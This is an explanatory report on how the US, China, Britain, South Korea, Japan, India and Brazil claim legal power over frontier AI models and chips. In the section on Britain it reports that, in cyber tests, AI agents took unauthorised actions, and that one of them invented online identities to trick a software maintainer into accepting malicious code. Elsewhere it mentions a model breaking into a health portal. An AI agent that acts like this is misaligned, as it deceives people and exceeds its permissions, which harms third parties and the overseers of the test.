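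The second was a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on emerging technologies essential to national security. It helps the government because it allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technologies identified under an earlier part of the same section, which calls for interagency review and public comment. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process. Kessler's testimony suggests that at least the interagency review did not happen in the usual form.

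Even if both provisions applied, the department could require a licence only for an export. Sending the weights to a computer in Toronto would be an export, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers when a customer there asked the model a question.

The regulations also cover some transfers inside the United States. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa is. If that engineer opens a file of controlled weights, the company has probably made a deemed export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law, but notes that controlling them could deny access to some of the researchers a company needs to fix a safety problem.

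| What a foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A copy of closed weights, sent abroad | Yes, but the sender needs a licence only if a rule covers the model |
| Access to the weights as an employee in the United States | Probably a deemed export |
| Answers to prompts | Doubtful |
| Weights that anyone may download | Generally outside the regulations |

Whether the government can cut off ordinary customers depends on the third row. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not "release" the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the possibility of access does not by itself reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using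 software in the cloud is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

The government's best reply is that a user may be able to obtain much of what makes a model valuable without access to its weights. In *distillation*, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

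The regulations' treatment of ordinary software weakens that reply. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a computer translates it into *object code*, which the computer can run. A skilled engineer can recover some of the source code from the object code with a lot of work. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule, so showing it to a foreign employee in Texas is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model but not for a program. Distillation would also justify a narrower order, aimed at mass querying by particular laboratories.

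Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The company would clearly have released that answer to whoever asked for it. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole. A ban on everything would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides never settled in public whether they could.

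### Publication and free speech

The regulations generally exclude software and technology that a company has published. The Harvard essay suggests that this exclusion could plausibly exempt Anthropic, since it covers widely disseminated software. That reading seems generous, because although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, only a small circle could obtain a copy, and selling access to a secret file is not publishing it. The exclusion matters far more for open-weight models.

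The free-speech argument is more serious, but it depends on whether the Constitution protects what a model produces. That question is unsettled, and a licence to publish weights raises it too. If the Constitution does protect a model's output, Anthropic could object to a ban on speaking to foreigners, and its American customers could claim a right to receive the answers. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about mail from communist countries. The government would reply that it never forbade Americans to use Fable, and that Anthropic cut them off because it couldn't tell them from foreign users.

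That reply may work better next time. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq (2026). With that information, a company could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would leave few Americans with a reason to sue.

The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. That law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The 2018 export Act adopts the same limit, in 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), so the argument also applies to the June order. One customer made this argument in court, according to the Harvard Law Review.

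On balance, the department had a reasonable claim to control Fable's weights but a weak one to control its customers' questions. Congress seems to have noticed this gap, because in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. A bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the bureau's own lobbying for the bill, reported in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), makes it stronger.

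### The Legion lawsuit

No court has ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion relied on its contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows.

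Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision as arbitrary. Legion faced an obstacle that has little to do with AI, which is that Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export Act from that law. To overturn an exempt decision, a challenger must show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, so a decision that is merely foolish or badly explained can survive.

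The case ended before a judge could consider it. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. In a separate ruling in August, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. That ruling does not cover the June export order, but another company could make a similar argument if it had evidence of a similar motive.

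An export order can be effective even if the legal power behind it is doubtful, because defying it can bring criminal penalties, and a company would have to risk them while it waited for a hearing. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress replace this arrangement with a model-review agency that has its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. Anthropic also wants officials to be able to block an unsafe release, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

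### How American law follows a chip

Chips present fewer puzzles, because they are objects and somebody has to ship them. The difficulty is that Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. American law reaches them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which treats some goods made abroad as subject to US export law because American technology helped to make them. For an advanced AI chip, the rule works roughly like this:

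1. Did the maker use listed American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment came from such technology?
2. Is the chip powerful enough to fall under the AI chip controls?
3. Is it going to China or another restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters there?

If the answer to all three is yes, the maker needs an American licence. For example, a Shanghai company might design a chip and hire TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Even if no American takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States, TSMC needs a licence before delivering it because its factory depends on American machines.

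The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and expanded them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 rules also restricted what chip factories "wherever located" could supply to blacklisted companies, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The controls depend on who the customer is as well as where the chips are shipped. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

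International law gives this rule less support than American law does. States may regulate their own nationals abroad, but it is doubtful that a machine has a nationality, or that everything made with it shares that nationality. European governments made this objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington dropped the measures within months. The United States has a better argument when a chip could help a foreign army, because a state may protect its essential security interests.

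In practice, Washington can enforce the rule without sending inspectors to Taiwan, because chipmakers need American tools, software and customers, and it can cut them off from all three.

Officials can also approve exports under a licence requirement. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The next month the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released by a House committee, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

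### The rule that covered weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to build a worldwide system for controlling exports of advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export them to any country except 18 allies and partners. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while the most sensitive destinations faced a presumption of refusal.

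The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but not models with published weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes how it extended the foreign direct product rule to models, treating a model as a product of the data centre that trained it. If a company in Brazil had trained a large enough closed model on controlled chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to anyone abroad.

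The AI Diffusion Rule was probably the most far-reaching attempt by any government to control AI development abroad, but it was never put into practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The rule might have helped the department in June, because a listed category for weights would have identified the technology the department was controlling. It would not have solved the harder problem, because a control on weights does not cover a customer who only sends prompts.

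### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres in Malaysia. The chips did not go to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power is a service outside the export regulations.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the limit is equal to about

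12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That number is small compared with a frontier data centre, but a Chinese company could still train a model comparable to Kimi K2 Thinking in about five months without crossing the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

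The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need a licence if it starts using chips it has already installed to serve a restricted customer. Existing operators have 90 days to get one. They cannot avoid the rule by training a model themselves and handing it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

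The owner of Juniper's Dublin data centre would need a licence from the US government to rent 1,000 spare H100s to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if the owner were Irish and had never done business in the United States.

WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act authorizes the new rule, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the June letter. But the rule is easier to defend than the letter because it attaches a condition to a physical product, and governments have long limited what buyers may do with sensitive goods. The regulations also define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's use, so the bureau can argue that a transfer has occurred even when the chips haven't moved. The bureau's case is weakest when the operator bought its chips years ago without any such condition.

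The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries were already under similar controls.

Enforcement depends heavily on private companies checking their customers. Suppliers must ask who uses a foreign data centre and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. American officials cannot search the data centre themselves, but they can punish its owner. On 23 November the department blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

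### The bills in the defence act

Congress may soon put some of these controls into statute. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China. The original bill would require the department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so this would rarely stop a sale that the White House wanted. A much tougher version that circulated in November would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or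 giving it remote access to them.

To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms that help show where a chip has gone. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls these mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, and threaten wider American controls on suppliers that kept selling them.

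If enacted, the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would give the department a much firmer basis for the November rule. It would support a repeat of the June order only if the department first established that the model itself was a controlled item.

### Chips and models outside American control

US export controls work only where someone needs something American. The United States has nothing to withhold when a chip is designed in China and made there with Chinese machines. Most Chinese chip factories still use some American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule may legally apply to their chips, but American officials cannot stop a shipment from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Guizhou.

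Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. Huawei's chips are generally weaker than Nvidia's, so the count is a poor measure of computing power, and China still has a small share of the world's total. But the increase shows that the supply outside American control is growing quickly.

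The former congressman blames the controls for this growth. He compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under arms-export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. The comparison is partly convincing, because a buyer who fears losing a supplier has a reason to find another. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before the 2022 controls, so Huawei would probably have expanded anyway, though more slowly.

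The June order gave users of American models a similar reason to look elsewhere. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic and stands to gain from such worries, but the European Commission also responded by saying that Europe needed technological sovereignty.

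The United States has even less control over published weights than over Chinese chips, because its export regulations generally exclude published weights. The government could try to stop an American company from publishing its next model, subject to the First Amendment, but it has no such power over Moonshot in Beijing. While Fable 5 was unavailable, a programmer in Toronto could still download a capable Chinese model and run it on a rented machine, and there was no company to which the Commerce Department could send a letter to prevent this.

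## What powers do China, Britain, South Korea and other countries claim?

The Chinese government, unlike the US Commerce Department, can send officials to Moonshot's offices in Beijing. It also controls AI releases more tightly than the EU or the United States does, because a company must register a chatbot with the state before offering it to the Chinese public.

### China: registration before release

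The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people post online, is the country's AI regulator. It and six other agencies issued China's main rules on generative AI in July 2023, and these took effect that August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. As in Europe, the law covers foreign developers that serve the local market, wherever they trained their models.

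Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which includes a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics. An earlier draft would have required the assessment from every provider, according to the Library of Congress (2023). In practice, companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch, so the filing requirement works as a licence. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

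The assessment is mostly about speech. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* reports that companies must filter politically sensitive content out of their training data, and that a chatbot must pass an ideological test before release. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of prohibited questions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the same article that users writing in English can get around Chinese chatbots' safeguards more easily than those of American chatbots. A model could therefore pass the test and still help a determined hacker.

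Article 19 gives inspectors broad powers. Providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to them and give them technical help. The article has no compute threshold, and inspectors do not need to suspect a violation. If a company refuses to correct a problem, Article 21 lets the authorities suspend the service.

More recently the CAC has gone beyond regulating speech to require controls on models' behaviour, ways to trace models, safety tests, and protection against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), a commentary on American and Chinese incident reporting.

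The 2023 measures do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so Moonshot could run a dangerous model internally without registering it. Officials can still apply pressure in other ways. Lee and Hedlin report that the government sent people from the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. They do not report any orders, but they argue that the authorities will eventually have to require testing before release.

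China may struggle to do that testing well. It has no central agency for AI safety, and several ministries share the work. Lee and Hedlin note that many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's strongest models or inspect its records.

### Foreign services and the Chinese internet

Article 20 covers services provided from abroad that break Chinese rules. The CAC can tell other agencies to take "technical measures" against them, which in practice means blocking them on networks inside China. Officials seldom need to block a frontier model now, because the major American models are mostly unavailable in China, according to Mint, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve customers there.

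The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. It lets Chinese authorities pursue any foreign organisation or person whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity, and freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. The previous version covered only foreign attacks on critical infrastructure. If OpenAI's experimental model had broken into a health portal in Beijing instead of an Australian one, China would have had a clear statute to cite, but it could have frozen OpenAI's assets only if it had found some within its reach.

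The law could also allow a risk to count as an effect, because a foreign activity can *endanger* cybersecurity before it damages anything. The authorities could therefore claim jurisdiction over a threat. However, they can impose sanctions only if the consequences are serious, and the law does not mention the development of powerful models as a danger in itself.

### China's limits on exporting models

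Chinese officials have also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new limits on exporting frontier models, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported in July 2026.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 items to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would ban exports of six of the 23 AI items and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposed bans include tools that generate malicious code for attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classifies as "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

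A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation, for example of performance, safety or usage.

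No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, which measures training compute, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second, which is 2 trillion weights. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each task, so the weight threshold covers models that the compute threshold misses. But developers can avoid it by building a model with just under 2 trillion weights. The ranking test is harder to avoid, but also harder to predict, because the draft does not say whose rankings count.

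Chinese officials have defined an export more clearly than Commerce Secretary Lutnick did. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), foreigners could keep using a covered model through a website, an app or an API without anyone needing a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), installing the model on servers abroad would be an export, though a company using its own foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

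The draft is lenient towards open weights. It excludes technology that is already public, and the government has promised automatic licences for open-source exports. Even with automatic licences, officials would learn who is about to publish what, and they could later stop issuing the licences.

One part of the announcement has been binding since 16 October and requires companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register before selling or licensing the technology abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, or doing anything else the ministry later specifies. The rule on foreign control follows Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review, and under the draft a similar sale would need an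 export licence. Akin considers the scope of the registration duty unsettled, which matters most to a company about to publish model weights without a contract or buyer.

Companies have already become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without weights and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' hacking abilities. The draft was probably not the only reason, since American developers had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the list as a draft on 1 December.

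### Britain: testing without a legal right

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within government, tests frontier models before release. No statute entitles it to see them, and it cannot enter a laboratory or delay a launch. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that AISI's access came from "capability, not statute", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He meant that developers share their models because the institute's scientists are good at evaluating them.

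This has worked better than one might expect. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, two years after its founding, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lee and Hedlin put its yearly budget at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

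Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 cybersecurity tests. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the tests, as eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, so ordinary customers would probably see such behaviour less often. The tests also show that a public inspector's own testing can cause the kind of incident it is meant to detect.

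Developers' cooperation with the institute has limits. At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that the institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan replied that the institute had evaluated the models fully. Mint reported that the institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 after Washington asked developers to let American officials test new models first.

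Narayan worries that a legal duty could damage a relationship that already gives Britain early access. His concern is reasonable, because a company that must hand over a model may hand over as little as the law allows. But the British government has no remedy when a company refuses access, or when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Narayan said "We cannot stop those models" when asked whether Britain could stop a release. British law gives the government no power to do so today, but Parliament could change the law. It could require testing before a model can be sold in Britain, on the same territorial basis as the EU's AI Act, and give inspectors a right to enter Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

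British regulators have some powers over what AI services produce. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from foreign services with many British users, fine them, and ask a court to block them. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. The act deals with harmful content, so it would not let Ofcom examine a model for its ability to hack into a power station.

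### Britain's missing bill

In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and the institute independent of his department, according to Tech Monitor. Two years later Britain still has no law on frontier AI. In September 2026 the government declined to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

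The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) says ministers will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. That would give officials information about accidents, but not the right to test a model.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to get access to a model or halt its deployment. The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select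 Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating the two bodies makes sense because developers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and the regulator could still use the scientists' findings.

The government has not adopted the plan. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

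### South Korea: a wide claim and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's similar duties had begun five months earlier, although The Korea Herald called South Korea the first country to set safety requirements for frontier systems (Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and can inspect companies, order them to correct violations, and suspend a service that threatens safety.

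Mondaq's *A closer look at Korea's foundational AI Act* explains that the act covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market or users. This provision applies the effects principle, and it reaches further than the EU's rules on models because it does not require a sale. Its wording doesn't require the effect to be substantial, but Korean courts may add that condition. In 2014 the Supreme Court read a similar clause in the country's competition law as covering only direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects.

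If an American company withheld a model from Koreans but one of its agents hacked a bank in Seoul, the ministry could argue that the model had affected the Korean market. Its case would be stronger against a company that had Korean customers.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds, which the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists:

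- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of 1 million Korean users a day over three months

The representative answers the ministry's inquiries and handles safety reports. Korean officials expected OpenAI and Google to need one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

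The act's frontier safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further conditions in its enforcement decree. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. By ChinaTalk's figures, the duties would not cover any Chinese model released by late October 2026. Korean companies can download several of those models freely, so the duties miss some of the most capable systems that Koreans are likely to run themselves.

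The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, and it applies to refusing an inspection as well as to breaking a corrective order (Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026)). For a company with exactly 1 trillion won in revenue, that is

30 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.003%

The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be a thousand times the Korean fine. A large developer could treat the Korean fine as a trivial expense, so the ministry's leverage comes from its power to suspend a service.

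For now the ministry is using these powers very little. It has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will defer investigations and fines except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Deferring fines gives small companies time to learn the rules, but deferring investigations of frontier developers is harder to justify, because the ministry could learn a good deal from inspecting them without punishing anyone.

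### Japan: a duty to cooperate, with no penalty

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The act directs the government to investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and to give companies guidance. Companies must cooperate, but the act sets no fines for those that don't, requires no licence, and gives the government no power to halt a release. Japan's AI Safety Institute studies how to evaluate models but cannot compel access to them.

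Japan's government can still raise concerns with foreign companies. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyright with Sora 2, a video generator that people had been using to make videos of anime characters. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so it is hard to know how much the request achieved. To do more than ask, Japan has to rely on its general laws on copyright, privacy and crime.

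Japan's approach places little burden on companies and lets officials start talking with them early. It has the same weakness as Britain's, and Japan has less testing experience to offer developers in return.

### India and Brazil: the powers of a customer

India imports most of the frontier systems it uses. In March 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indians any "under-tested" or unreliable model. Start-ups objected, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the authority to require this. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, and in November 2025 the government concluded in its AI guidelines that India did not yet need a separate AI law.

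India can still act under its Information Technology Act of 2000. The act covers offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India, and it lets the government block online services on grounds such as national security and public order. India used this power to block TikTok in 2020. The government can also restrict its own use of AI, as the finance ministry did in early 2025 when it told staff not to use ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices.

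Shivam points out that Indian businesses build on open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that China's draft export rules make future releases uncertain. The businesses can keep the copies they have, but India has no legal means of obtaining the next version if a supplier withholds it.

Brazil has used its data protection law to restrict AI training. The law applies to foreign companies that collect personal data in Brazil or offer services to people there. In July 2024 the national data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

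The case shows that a large importing country can change how a foreign developer behaves if it accepts losing some services for a while. But that power is narrow. The authority could intervene because Meta was using Brazilians' personal data, and it would have had no similar claim over a dangerous model trained without such data. Kenya, in the Juniper example, faces a similar limit. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, but it was not designed for testing whether a model can hack.

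### The jurisdictions compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Reach" means what connects a foreign developer, or a foreign user, to the law.

| Jurisdiction | Power | Trigger | Reach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Inspect and restrict | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; extra duties usually above 10^25 operations | Sale or free release in the EU | Information requests to more than 30 companies; no fines or orders |
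| United States (federal) | Test by agreement; license exports; restrict through export orders | Export of controlled items, or an "is informed" letter | American models and chips made with American technology, worldwide | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order in June 2026, lifted within three weeks |
| California and New York | Require disclosure and incident reports | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers anywhere in California's law; New York's needs some activity in the state | California's law in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |
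| China | Inspect, license and restrict | Offering generative AI to the public; exporting listed technology | Services that reach the mainland; foreign threats to its cybersecurity | Hundreds of registered services; export registration since October 2026 |
| Britain | Test by agreement | The developer's consent | Any developer that agrees | More than 30 models tested by October 2025 |
| South Korea | Inspect and restrict | AI business activity; frontier safety duties from 10^26 operations | Effects on the Korean market or users | Grace period; most investigations and fines deferred |
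| Japan | Investigate and advise, without penalties | Harm to people's rights | Requests to foreign companies | Request to OpenAI over Sora 2 |
| Australia | Prosecute hacking; a regulator with testing powers is planned | Unauthorised access to restricted data | Conduct abroad that causes harm in Australia | No prosecution over the OpenAI intrusions |
| India | Block services | National security or public order | Services available in India | Permission rule for AI models dropped after two weeks in 2024 |
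| Brazil | Inspect and restrict the use of personal data | Processing personal data | Data collected in Brazil or services offered there | Two-month ban on Meta's AI training with Brazilians' data in 2024 |

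## What happens when two governments make conflicting demands about one model?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Neither government had a law to rely on, because the institute tests models only by agreement and the White House had only made a request. In the disputes over access that became public in 2026, the American government prevailed, at least for a while.

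### Allies asking for access

The September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That reason is sensible, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. But British banks and hospitals run much of the same software, so a long delay in sharing the models leaves them exposed.

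Anthropic had already left the institute out once, when it gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but they had no confirmation (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). In April the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to receive the first version of Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

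The White House dropped its request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute has since tested at least one more model early, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It published the results on 1 December, and OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

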